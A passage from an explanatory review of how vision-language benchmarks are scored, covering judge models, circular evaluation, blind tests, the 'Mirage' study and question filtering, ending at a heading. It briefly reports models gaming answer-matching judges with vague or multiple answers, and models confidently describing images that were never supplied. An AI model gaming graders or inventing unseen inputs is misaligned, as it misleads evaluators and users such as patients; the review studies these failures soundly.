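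A developer can avoid this penalty by training a model on the benchmark's own style. Besides moondream2, Laurençon and colleagues cite MM1-3B-Chat, another small model trained on some VQA v2 questions. It beat GPT-4V by 4.8 points, even though GPT-4V was told to keep its answers short. They suggest that showing a model a few examples of the expected format would reduce the bias, but less than training does. The bias is also weaker on benchmarks that leave little choice of wording. TextVQA answers are mostly copied from the image, and the mathematics benchmark MathVista specifies whether a number should be whole or have two decimal places.

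Wording may not explain the whole 4.8-point gap between the two models. Training on VQA v2 also teaches a model which answers are common, which helps it guess. Having people mark both models' answers would show how much of the gap came from wording.

Exact matching can fail completely when answers are full sentences. *VISTAQA* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to answer a question and mark the part of the image that supports the answer, compared three ways of scoring 250 responses against human judgement. Exact matching agreed with people 52.0% of the time, but its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.00. Its F1 score was also zero, which implies that it rejected all 250 responses and agreed with people only on the 52% that were wrong. Two judge models, Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-5.4, had kappas of 0.840 and 0.864.

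### Taking away the options

Multiple choice avoids disputes over wording as long as the software can tell which option the model chose. When Liu and colleagues marked replies to MMBench by searching for an option letter, VisualGLM-6B scored 39.9% and InstructBLIP-7B scored 57.1%. They then had GPT-4 match the remaining replies to options, which raised VisualGLM-6B to 63.1%, ahead of InstructBLIP-7B at 61.4%. The replies were the same, so the original 17-point gap came entirely from how the two models expressed their choices.

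A more basic objection is that choosing an answer from a list is easier than producing one. Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, tested this while building DatBench, a capability suite from the data-curation company DatologyAI. They took items from 33 datasets, sorted them into nine skills and ran 27 models on them. The models were fairly small, with 1 to 10 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The team then revised the collection in four steps:

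1. They removed the options from multiple-choice questions where they could, and used circular evaluation for some of the others.
2. They discarded questions that models could answer without the image.
3. They discarded items with wrong reference answers, ambiguous questions or images too coarse to show the answer.
4. They selected the items that best separated strong models from weak ones, and reserved up to 20% of the places for valid items that no model had solved.

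DatBench-Full is the larger collection that remains after the third step. The fourth step makes DatBench about 13 times faster to run on average. In document understanding, 40% of the items provided about 90% of the total power to separate models. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that different items might best separate larger models.

The largest effect of removing the options was on AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams. Average accuracy across the 27 models fell from 77.56% to 40.53%, with Qwen3-30B as the judge of the open answers. Lost guessing can account for only part of this. Suppose each question has four options, and a model either knows the answer or picks at random:

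share known + (1 − share known) / 4 = 0.7756

share known = (0.7756 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.701

Under these assumptions, the models could answer about 70.1% of the questions without guessing, so they should have scored about that once the options were removed. Guessing therefore explains about 7.5 of the 37 points lost, leaving about 29.5 unexplained.

But models can often rule out some options, which makes their guesses better than random. If they could always narrow the choice to two, the share of questions they knew would be 55.1%, and guessing would explain 22.4 points, leaving almost 15 unexplained. The rest could come from terms being harder to recall than to recognise, from questions that are unclear without their options, or from a judge that rejects good answers. These causes can't be separated using average scores alone. Human marking of the open answers would at least show how much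 was due to the judge.

Joshi and colleagues found many questions unclear without options. They kept MMBench and MME-RealWorld, a benchmark of detailed real-world scenes, in multiple-choice form because the options often indicate what kind of answer the question needs. Some of MME-RealWorld's counting questions show so many objects that asking for an exact count would be unreasonable, and the options test only whether a model can tell tens from hundreds. They also had to keep the options in LogicVista, a set of visual puzzles, because its answers are pictures.

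The effect of removing options also varies greatly between benchmarks. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) compares the two formats, with the same judge model throughout, on A-OKVQA, which requires outside knowledge, and on HRBench-4K and V*Bench, which test fine detail in large images. The table gives accuracy with options, followed by accuracy without them:

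| Model | A-OKVQA | HRBench-4K | V*Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 78.0 → 32.0 | 45.9 → 30.8 | 34.4 → 31.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 67.1 → 33.2 | 29.9 → 20.0 | 31.2 → 39.0 |
| LLaVA-OV | 81.3 → 33.5 | 53.9 → 13.3 | 62.4 → 61.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 79.4 → 34.5 | 47.9 → 30.3 | 47.5 → 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 86.8 → 30.3 | 69.6 → 46.0 | 77.3 → 65.5 |

Removing the answer options sharply lowered scores on only some of the three benchmarks, so producing an answer is not always much harder than choosing one. On V*Bench, three of the five models lost less than 4 points and LLaVA-1.5 gained almost 8. On A-OKVQA, the models scored between 67.1% and 86.8% with options but only between 30.3% and 34.5% without them, and the model that scored highest with options scored lowest without them. That such different models scored so similarly without options suggests that the open questions or their reference answers were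 limiting the results. If a question has several good answers and the reference lists only one, even an excellent model will often be marked wrong.

Answer options can also contain clues to which one is correct. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to pick the right option without seeing the question or the image. On MMMU-Pro items it had not seen in training, it was right 51% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choice. In a text benchmark, the researchers found one question whose correct option was far longer than the others and another whose correct option was the only one without a unit. The experiment shows that the clues exist, but not how often ordinary models use them, since this model was trained specifically to find them.

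### Circular evaluation

MMBench's circular evaluation keeps questions multiple-choice but makes lucky guesses much less likely to count. It asks each question once per option, shifting every option by one place each time. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of four apples. A model gives the right number in the first two rounds, when "4" is option A and then option D, but chooses "1" in the third, when "4" is option C. One wrong answer fails the item, so the software can skip the fourth round.

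With four options, a random guesser's chance of passing all four rotations is (1/4)⁴, or about 0.4%, compared with 25% for an ordinary question. The difference is even larger when evaluators run many models and check whether any of them solved an item. Among ten random guessers, the chance of at least one correct answer to an ordinary question is:

1 − (3/4)¹⁰ = 0.94

An item could appear solvable 94% of the time even if no model knew the answer. Under circular evaluation, that falls to about 4%.

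Circular evaluation also exposes models that favour one position. A model that always chooses option A will score about 25% on ordinary four-option questions but zero under this method. On MMBench, OpenFlamingo v2 fell from 36.7% to 2.6%, while GPT-4V fell from 85.1% to 74.3%. If GPT-4V had an independent 85.1% chance of success in each of four rounds, it would pass them all only about 52% of the time, so most of its errors must have been on a limited set of questions that it got wrong repeatedly.

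Circular evaluation can also widen the gaps between models. The larger version of LLaVA-v1.5 led the smaller one on MMBench by 2.1 points with ordinary scoring and by 4.7 points with circular evaluation. In DatBench, some models that scored 20–30% on ordinary multiple choice scored close to zero with circular evaluation.

An evaluator who only needs to rank models can reasonably skip the extra rounds and save computing time. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) found that models ranked in broadly the same order under ordinary and circular scoring, and concluded that ordinary scoring is enough for a fair comparison. Option position may also affect newer models less. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, shuffling or relabelling the options had little effect on accuracy. There is more reason to rotate the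 options when testing whether a weak model has a skill at all, because an ordinary score of 30% may be almost no evidence of that skill.

### Judge models with a reference answer

Chandak and colleagues think evaluators should remove the options from multiple-choice questions rather than try to repair the format. A judge would then check whether each response means the same as the reference answer, which is called semantic matching. They distinguish this from asking a judge to mark responses without the reference, which requires the judge to be able to answer the question itself.

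Their first test used MATH, a set of text-only mathematics problems whose answers software can check reliably. They marked responses from Qwen2.5-7B in several ways and measured how well each agreed with the software, using Scott's pi:

π = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Correcting for chance matters because raw agreement can be misleading. If a model is right 70% of the time, a marker that accepts every answer will agree with the truth 70% of the time. Its pi would be about −0.18, because 70% is below the chance agreement given by the formula.

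| Way of marking | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Choosing the option the model considers likeliest, without showing it the options | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Asking about each option separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as judge, with the reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, with the reference answer | 0.98 |

A 1.7-billion-parameter judge that had the reference answer did better than a 671-billion-parameter judge that did not. About 85% of the disagreements behind the low figure for multiple choice were cases where the model chose the right option but could not produce the answer itself. The software marked those choices correctly, so the disagreements show that choosing an answer and producing one are different tasks. They count against multiple choice only if the evaluator wants to measure whether a model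 can produce answers. Chandak and colleagues accept that multiple choice reliably measures how well models do on multiple-choice tests.

Two of the researchers marked about 800 answers written in ordinary language for each of two text benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, against the reference answers. They kept only questions that were clear without options and had a single correct answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. The best judge models agreed with a human marker about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Some models' ranks changed considerably from their multiple-choice ranks. Marking with a judge cost no more overall than multiple choice, because models wrote shorter responses when they had no options to discuss.

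These results are good evidence that a judge model can recognise a paraphrase, but weaker evidence about VQA, where many questions have more than one good answer. Chandak and colleagues excluded such questions and state that their findings do not apply to these questions. Yet in the study by Mañas and colleagues, correct answers were most often wrongly rejected because the question had several valid answers. The kappas of 0.84 and 0.86 in VISTAQA are probably a better guide to how well judges perform on questions about images.

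Recent studies suggest that judges with a reference answer are more often too strict than too lenient. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges marking 624 answers to text questions wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found the same tendency for vision-language models on legal tasks. GPT-4o rejected 17 responses that a human marker had accepted and accepted none that the marker had rejected, and agreement between the two was low (kappa = 0.38). Many of the 17 had the right general category but not the specific wording of the reference. Because the study used only one human marker, it is unclear whether GPT-4o was too strict or the marker too generous.

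A judge model may also ignore the reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that judges often failed to mark by the reference when researchers replaced it with one that contradicted what the models had learned in training. This could matter for images of unusual things, such as a blue banana. If the reference answer is "blue", a judge that cannot see the image might mark "yellow" as correct instead.

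Models can try to exploit a judge by giving vague answers or several answers at once. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026) found that right-or-wrong marking resists this better than graded marking.

Changing the judge can affect a score far more than rerunning the same judge. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, three runs with the same judge typically differed by a few hundredths of a point, while changing the judge moved scores for the same answers by up to 14.7 points. Other pairs of judges agree closely, such as the two in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), which gave the same verdict on 96.6% of answers. Judges that agree can still be wrong, since both may reject the same good answers when a reference is incomplete.

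*Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026) describes a procedure that accepts any exact match and has three judge models from different developers decide the other answers by majority vote. Voting can reduce the effect of one judge's quirks, but it cannot add a correct answer that is missing from the reference.

Even perfect marking would not show how a model arrived at its answer. Human markers and judge models would all accept "The toilet is white" if the toilet in the picture is white. But Joshi and colleagues give "What color is the toilet?" as an example of a question that a model answered correctly without the picture, because most toilets are white.

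## Testing models with the image removed

Anything that leads a model to the right answer without the image, such as knowing that most toilets are white, is a text shortcut. An answer reached this way is no evidence that the model can see. To count the questions models can answer without images, researchers run a blind test, which repeats the whole benchmark with the images withheld. A model's vision gap is its score with the images minus its score without them.

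The 2015 paper that introduced the first large VQA benchmark included scores for models that received only the questions, and Goyal and colleagues later compared results on VQA v2 with those of a language-only model. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, trace such blind tests through these papers and a 2016 study of Visual7W, a multiple-choice dataset. In that study, models that received only the question and the options were competitive with models that also received the image.

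Early blind models learned what to guess from a benchmark's own training questions. Large language models also bring general knowledge, so they can often guess with no practice at all. The makers of MMStar, a benchmark from 2024, used this as a filter: they threw out candidate questions that language models had answered correctly without the image, then chose the final set by hand. They also proposed two measures:

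multimodal gain = score with images − score without images

multimodal leakage = score without images − score of the underlying language model (or zero, if this is negative)

Multimodal gain is the vision gap, or a model's score with images minus its score without them. Multimodal leakage is the model's score without images minus the score of the language model that its developers started from. Suppose a vision-language model scores 60% with images and 45% without them, and the original language model scores 35% on the same questions. The gain is 15 points and the leakage is 10. Neither model saw images in the runs used to calculate leakage, so the 10 points must come from something the vision-language model learned during training on images and text. One possible cause is contamination.

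A more benign possible explanation is that the model learned to follow the answer format. When Brown and colleagues gave a text-only language model the questions from CV-Bench, a test of basic visual skills, many of its answers began with a word instead of an option letter. Marking those answers wrong, instead of giving them chance-level credit, would have lowered its score by about 5 points. A later model that had only learned to reply with a letter would then appear to have about 5 points of leakage.

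### How many questions models can answer blind

The largest blind test of this kind comes from *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*. While building DatBench, Joshi and colleagues withheld the images from all 27 of their models and discarded the questions that too many of them still answered correctly. These questions were of three kinds:

- **World knowledge:** "How many stages are in the development of a mosquito?" The answer, four, is the same whatever the diagram looks like.
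- **Visual stereotypes:** the colour of a toilet, which a model can guess from what such objects usually look like.
- **Symbolic reasoning:** how many times someone writes the digit 2 when listing the numbers from 1 to 30. The question contains everything needed to work out the answer, which is 13.

| Skill | Items tested | Discarded as solvable blind |
|---|---|---|
| General question answering | 220,413 | 72.07% |
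| Charts | 12,248 | 47.95% |
| Mathematics and logic | 12,367 | 47.77% |
| Text in scenes | 13,990 | 43.27% |
| Counting | 39,079 | 41.62% |
| Documents | 118,580 | 40.39% |
| Grounding (locating a described object) | 36,960 | 27.65% |
| Spatial reasoning | 8,462 | 18.98% |
| Diagrams and tables | 9,021 | 16.43% |
| **All** | **471,120** | **53.95%** |

It would be easy to read the first row as saying that models can answer 72% of general questions without looking. But VQA v2 supplied about 97% of that group, and for VQA v2 a single success among the 27 models was enough to discard a question. If each model had an independent 5% chance of guessing an answer, at least one would succeed on most items:

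1 − 0.95²⁷ = 0.75

Yes/no questions are very unlikely to survive, because they have only two possible answers and just one of the 27 models has to pick the right one. The 72% therefore measures how often at least one model gets a question right, through luck or knowledge, which is a much weaker condition than a typical model being able to answer it.

Joshi and colleagues set higher limits for multiple-choice questions to allow for guessing, discarding a question from MMBench or MMMU-Pro only if more than six models got it right. If 27 models picked at random among four options, about 53% of the questions would still exceed that limit. Real models don't guess independently, and some decline to answer, so the actual share discarded because of lucky guesses could be higher or lower.

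Blind scores for single models can be far lower than these figures suggest. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on 540 images and their questions from 21 public benchmarks, including TextVQA, GQA and OK-VQA. The models answered between 40% and 69% of the original questions correctly with the images, but only 5% to 9% without them. Blind scores were similarly low on new questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for the same images. These results don't justify the paper's conclusion that nobody can answer the questions from the text alone. The six models were fairly small, and a model that declines to guess gets a low blind score even on an easily guessed question.

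Joshi and colleagues also report vision gaps of 60.2 points for counting, 42.3 for grounding, 14.9 for spatial reasoning and 13.0 for mathematics. They take the small gaps as a sign that models rely heavily on text in those areas. This is plausible for mathematics, where the models could answer almost half of the questions without the image. The small gap for spatial reasoning more likely means that the models did badly with or without the image. The best of the 27 models scored just 36.8% on DatBench's spatial questions with the images, and a model's gap can't be larger than its score with the images. The team also discarded only 19% of the spatial items as solvable without the image, compared with 42% of the counting items.

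### "Mirage" and the arithmetic of blind scores

The models in DatBench had at most 10 billion parameters. In March 2026 a Stanford team reported blind tests of much larger ones. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, ran GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks, three medical and three general. They divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them, and called the result the mirage score:

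mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

With the images removed, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, and between 60% and 99% on individual benchmarks. In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, the psychologist and AI critic Marcus took this work as proof that "something is deeply wrong" with claims about these systems.

The ratio ignores chance, which makes the results look worse than they are. On a four-option test where the text gives no help, a model that scores 80% with the images will score about 25% without them by guessing. Its mirage score is then 25 / 80, or 31%, although every answer it knew came from the images. The distortion is greater when there are fewer options. Asadi and colleagues used 430 yes/no questions from VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark. On a yes/no test, a model with 70% accuracy with images would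 get a mirage score of 71% if it tossed a coin whenever the image was missing. This may partly explain why medical benchmarks came out as the most susceptible.

Subtracting the chance score from both numbers gives a fairer ratio:

adjusted ratio = (accuracy without images − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance)

For the four-option example, the result is (25 − 25) / (80 − 25) = 0, as it should be. Asadi and colleagues published the number of correct blind answers for three models on three of the benchmarks, which makes the calculation possible. MicroVQA tests the interpretation of microscope images, and MedXpertQA-MM tests medical expertise. Both have five options per question, so chance is 20%. For MMMU-Pro, the table uses 25% because the team describes its questions as having four options.

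| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 67% | 52% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 75% | 64% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 63% | 45% |
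| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 73% | 57% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 55% | 35% |

The average ratio falls from 63% to 47% after the correction, which is still high. Without any image, every model scored well above chance on every benchmark, including MMMU-Pro, whose makers had already removed the questions that four earlier language models could answer from text alone.

Two of the nine model-benchmark pairs contradict a central claim in *Mirage*, that blind accuracy was always larger than the extra accuracy gained from the images. Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% blind on MicroVQA and gained almost 37 points from the images. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% blind and gained almost 40 points. On all three benchmarks, it also had a lower blind score and a higher score with images than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. One comparison between a model and its predecessor is too little to establish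 a trend, but nothing here suggests that stronger models depend more on text.

Smaller models can also score well from text alone. In *MedQA-MM* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested open models in 13 configurations on questions from six medical datasets. The models averaged 62.63% with the image, question and answer options, 53.96% without the image, and 29.71% with only the answer options. If chance is about 20%, the adjusted ratio for text alone is (53.96 − 20) / (62.63 − 20), or about 80%. Many medical questions include a written case history, from which a doctor could often reach a diagnosis too. The text may therefore be a legitimate source of the answer, but a high score is then weak evidence that the model can read a scan.

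### Removing the image silently or asking for a guess

An evaluator can remove an image without comment or tell the model that it is missing. Asadi and colleagues removed the images without comment to get the scores above. The models received their usual instructions to base their answers on the image, and the multiple-choice versions also required exactly one option. A model could not point out that the image was missing without disobeying its instructions.

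To test whether models would point out a missing image, Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images that did not exist, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray showed, and sent them with no other instructions. On average, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Adding benchmark-style instructions raised the rate to 90–100% for most of them. The researchers call this behaviour a mirage, to distinguish it from ordinary hallucination, in which a model gets details of a real input wrong. Outside testing, if a patient's photograph fails to upload, the model may return a diagnosis instead of asking for the photograph.

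The team also tested GPT-5.1 with an added instruction, telling it that the image had been removed and asking for its best guess. Accuracy was lower than with silent removal on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. Across MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, GPT-5.1 scored higher without this instruction in 23, lower in 5 and the same in 2. If the instruction made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about once in a thousand tries.

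Asadi and colleagues argue that when the model answers as if it had the image, it draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when told to guess. The scores alone can't establish this. The extra instruction also asked the model to give a reason for its answer, which may have changed how it responded, and they tested only one model. Whatever the cause, filtering a benchmark by telling models to guess may leave in questions that they can answer without the image under ordinary test conditions. Blind scores are also comparable only if the evaluators used the same instructions.

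### Learned patterns and prior knowledge

A model that can't see the image can still answer correctly because it knows something about the world or because it has learned how the benchmark's answers are distributed. Asadi and colleagues showed the second with ReXVQA, a set of about 696,000 four-option questions on chest X-rays. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the public training questions and their answers, without the images. On the private test questions, it beat every large vision-language model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Contamination is an unlikely explanation, because Qwen2.5-3B was released about nine months before ReXVQA.

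This result is strong evidence against ReXVQA as a measure of radiological skill, because a system that has never received an X-ray can top the table. It is weaker evidence about the large models that the system beat. Unlike that system, those models and the radiologists had not studied 100,000 of the benchmark's questions, so the comparison doesn't show that the models relied on the same patterns.

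Most benchmarks for vision-language models have no separate training questions, so nobody can repeat this experiment on them directly. Brown and colleagues found a way round the problem by training on the test set itself. They present it as a check for a benchmark's designers to carry out before release, in these steps:

1. Divide the test questions at random into five equal groups, or folds.
2. Train a text-only language model (they used Qwen2-7B) on the questions, options and reference answers of four folds, without the images.
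3. Score it on the fifth fold, which it has not seen. For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. For a numerical question, the score depends on how close the answer is.
4. Repeat until each fold has served once as the fifth, so that every question has a score from a model that did not train on it.
5. Average the scores and subtract what the same language model scored before any training.

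The score before training reflects what the model already knew. The increase reflects what it could learn from the other questions in the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU (multiple choice) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

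VSI-Bench asks about the layout of rooms in videos, mostly with questions generated from templates. The answer to more than half of its counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera, books were the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that included them, while a bookcase was never the right answer in the 42 that included one. A model can learn these patterns in minutes and score well without being able to judge depth.

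An ordinary blind test is not enough, as comparing VSI-Bench with MMStar shows. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 24.2% on MMStar and 25.5% on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions. Both scores were close to random guessing, so neither benchmark seemed answerable without visual input. Training raised the scores by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

On MMMU, by contrast, training on the benchmark's other questions did not help models answer without the images, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without them. Brown and colleagues conclude that models can answer MMMU questions without the images mainly because they know the subject. Results from LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model available in three sizes, support this conclusion. Using a larger language model raised its MMMU score more than adding the images did.

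The lack of a gain on MMMU is less certain than the gains elsewhere. When Brown and colleagues counted only whether the model's top choice was right, instead of using probabilities, the model improved by 5.4 points. Qwen2-7B also had few MMMU questions to learn from. The validation set has 847 multiple-choice questions across 30 subjects, or about 28 per subject, while the ReXVQA experiment used 100,000 questions from a single field. A larger set of MMMU questions might reveal patterns that this one was too small to show, and Brown and colleagues describe the stress test as giving only a lower limit.

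Random folds can also put questions about the same room in both the training and test groups, so the model might learn facts about particular rooms. Keeping all the questions about a room in the same fold reduced the gain on VSI-Bench only from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

The stress test measures how exploitable a benchmark is. Ordinary models do not see the benchmark's reference answers, but they can still learn the same patterns if their training data comes from the same templates. Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 new questions with VSI-Bench's method, using different rooms, and trained the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on them. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 without them. A developer who saw only the 20.4-point gain would think the model had become much better at spatial reasoning.

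Researchers can test whether models use a suspected pattern by rewriting questions to remove it. Wang and colleagues did this with 306 medical questions in which the correct option was longer or more specific than the others. They edited the options to remove the difference but kept the image, the medical content and the correct answer. Accuracy fell by 6.58 points on average, and the models' choices shifted towards the edited wrong options. This is more direct evidence than a blind score because some of the models' correct answers depended on these cues even when they had the images.

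### Discarding the questions that models can guess

The two sources of blind success call for different repairs. A designer can deal with a lopsided answer distribution by adding questions with other answers. Prior knowledge is harder to neutralise, and most teams simply delete the questions that models can answer blind. Asadi and colleagues offer a procedure for this, B-Clean, that works on any existing benchmark:

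1. Run every model in the comparison without the images.
2. Remove each question that at least one of them answered correctly.
3. If desired, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any training set, then remove whatever else it can answer.
4. Run all the models on the remaining questions, this time with the images.

The team applied it to three models and skipped the optional third step. About a quarter of each benchmark was left. The table gives accuracy with images before and after the removal:

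| Benchmark | Items kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on the last two benchmarks, which Asadi and colleagues see as a sign that text shortcuts had inflated the original rankings. The new differences are only 2.0 and 1.1 points, well within sampling error for sets of about 500 questions. The disappearance of GPT-5.1's 8-point lead on MMMU-Pro is more notable.

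Part of the shrinkage is due to luck. Suppose three models guess at random on a five-option benchmark whose text contains no clues to the answers. At least one model would be right on about 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions, and B-Clean would delete those questions. With four options, the figure is 58%. The actual losses were 74% to 77%, so the models did better than random guessing, but many of the deleted questions may have been good tests of vision. Adding more models to the comparison produces more lucky guesses and shrinks the benchmark further.

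B-Clean removed 802 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions, including many that Gemini 3 Pro needed the image to answer. With images, the model correctly answered 68.8% of the original questions (about 717) and 23.2% of the remaining 240 (about 56), so it must have answered about 661 of the deleted questions correctly. Without images, it answered only 335 of the deleted questions correctly. The image therefore made the difference on more than 300 questions that B-Clean discarded as not needing one, usually because another model had guessed the answer.

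Gemini 3 Pro gained 23 points from the images on the questions that B-Clean kept, compared with 41 points on those it deleted. All three models scored close to the 20% expected by chance, or below it, on the kept questions. Perhaps these are very hard questions about microscope images. But a question with a wrong reference answer also passes the filter easily, because sensible guesses won't match that answer, and it remains unanswerable when the image is restored. Someone would have to read the 240 questions to find out which explanation is right. The filter worked much more as intended on MMMU-Pro, where Gemini 3 Pro gained 73 points from the images on the kept questions and about 24 on the deleted ones.

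The same selection effect appears in the 1,000 questions that Wang and colleagues chose and repaired for MedQA-MM. Models scored 5.21% on them from the text alone, far below what random guessing would give on a typical medical test with four or five options. Models can score that low if they decline to answer, or if the designers select questions that these models happen to guess wrong. In either case, other models may guess more of the answers correctly. Wang and colleagues therefore say that the set has fewer shortcuts, not that it has none. Asadi and colleagues similarly warn against using B-Clean scores to judge models that did not take part in the cleaning.

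Brown and colleagues compared their deletions with random ones, a check that B-Clean lacks. To make VSI-Bench-Debiased, they filtered each type of question by how predictable the answers were, removing 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. The score of the LLaVA-Video-7B version trained on the 10,000 similar questions fell from 44.7% to 32.0% without the videos and from 57.1% to 48.7% with them, so its vision gap widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. When the team deleted the same number of questions at random, the gap stayed at 12.4 points on average, so the choice of questions must have caused the change.

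Filtering widened the vision gap most for the two models with the highest blind scores and barely changed it for those with the lowest. The filters also removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones, so the new set tests a different mixture of skills. Brown and colleagues released it alongside the original. When they used a similar automatic procedure to remove 100 questions from MMMU, the effect on the vision gap was no different from that of removing questions at random. This fits their view that most blind success on MMMU comes from knowledge, which adjusting the answer distribution cannot remove.

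### Whether a model that can guess still uses the image

A model that can guess an answer without the image may still get it from the image when it has one, just as a person who expects a toilet to be white will still look at it. Every filter of this kind nevertheless assumes that a question the model can answer blind provides no evidence about its vision. Asadi and colleagues state that they do not claim models never use images, and Wang and colleagues add the same caution.

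A simple model shows how much the vision gap can understate. Suppose the image gives a model the answer to a share *v* of the questions, and it can guess a share *g* of them, whether or not it could also see the answer. Its score with images is then:

score with images = v + (1 − v) × g

If *v* is 80% and *g* is 50%, the model scores 90% with the images and 50% without them. The gap is only 40 points, even though the image was sufficient for 80% of the questions. Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of *v* from the two scores:

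v = (score with images − score without images) / (100 − score without images)

For MMMU-Pro, this gives 37% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 54% for GPT-5.1 and 66% for Gemini 3 Pro. The mirage scores for the same models were 73%, 63% and 55%. Both sets of figures come from the same results, but the mirage scores suggest that the models barely use the images, while the estimates of *v* suggest that two of them use the images fairly well. The estimate of *v* assumes that guessable questions are no easier or harder to answer from the image than the rest, which may be false. The mirage score also assumes that an answer available from the text did not come from the image, and the blind test cannot check this.

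Researchers following up *Mirage* have mostly tried to explain or reduce the behaviour, not dispute that it exists. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it inside two open models while the images were present. They labelled a response as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image. They then reworded questions slightly until the same image produced one mirage-like response and one that was not, and trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to distinguish the two.

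On VQA-RAD, a classifier that compared the members of each pair was right up to 97.4% of the time for the smaller model, while one that considered a single response at a time was right about 75% of the time. Accuracy was lower on MedXpertQA-MM, where the text reveals more about the answer. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two different failures: a model may ignore the image and answer from the text, or it may form an internal representation of an image that isn't there. Deleting guessable questions would not prevent the second. They leave the causal test of this hypothesis to later work. Their labels also share the blind test's weakness, since a model that sees a white toilet and describes it just as it would have guessed is labeled "mirage-like" even though it used the picture.

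Other follow-ups try to get models to withhold answers that the image can't support. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, found that 14 models gave unsupported answers 57.3–75.0% of the time when the image was blank, random noise or unrelated to the question. Their best detector cut the rate to about 6% by deciding which answers to withhold. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that extra training reduced similar rates from 45–88% to 3–18%, but the trained models also declined some questions with suitable images. Both approaches would make a missing image less dangerous. But a model trained to decline would score close to zero on a blind test, and its mirage score would also fall, even if it relied on text as much as before when given a suitable image.

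A blind test can show that a question does not require its image, but not whether a model uses the image when it has one. To test that, researchers have to change what the image shows instead of removing it. For example, if a model is asked the color of a toilet that is pink in the photograph, it will answer "pink" if it uses the image and "white" if it relies on what toilets usually look like.

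## Testing models with the image changed

One way to test a model is to ask it the same question about two pictures for which the correct answers differ. A model that answers from the question alone will give the same answer both times and be wrong at least once. *Yin and Yang* (2015) introduced pairs like this for yes/no questions about clip-art scenes, altering each scene so that the answer flipped. Photographs were harder to edit than clip art in 2016, so Goyal and colleagues had to search for suitable pairs when they built VQA v2.

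### How VQA v2 weakened guessing

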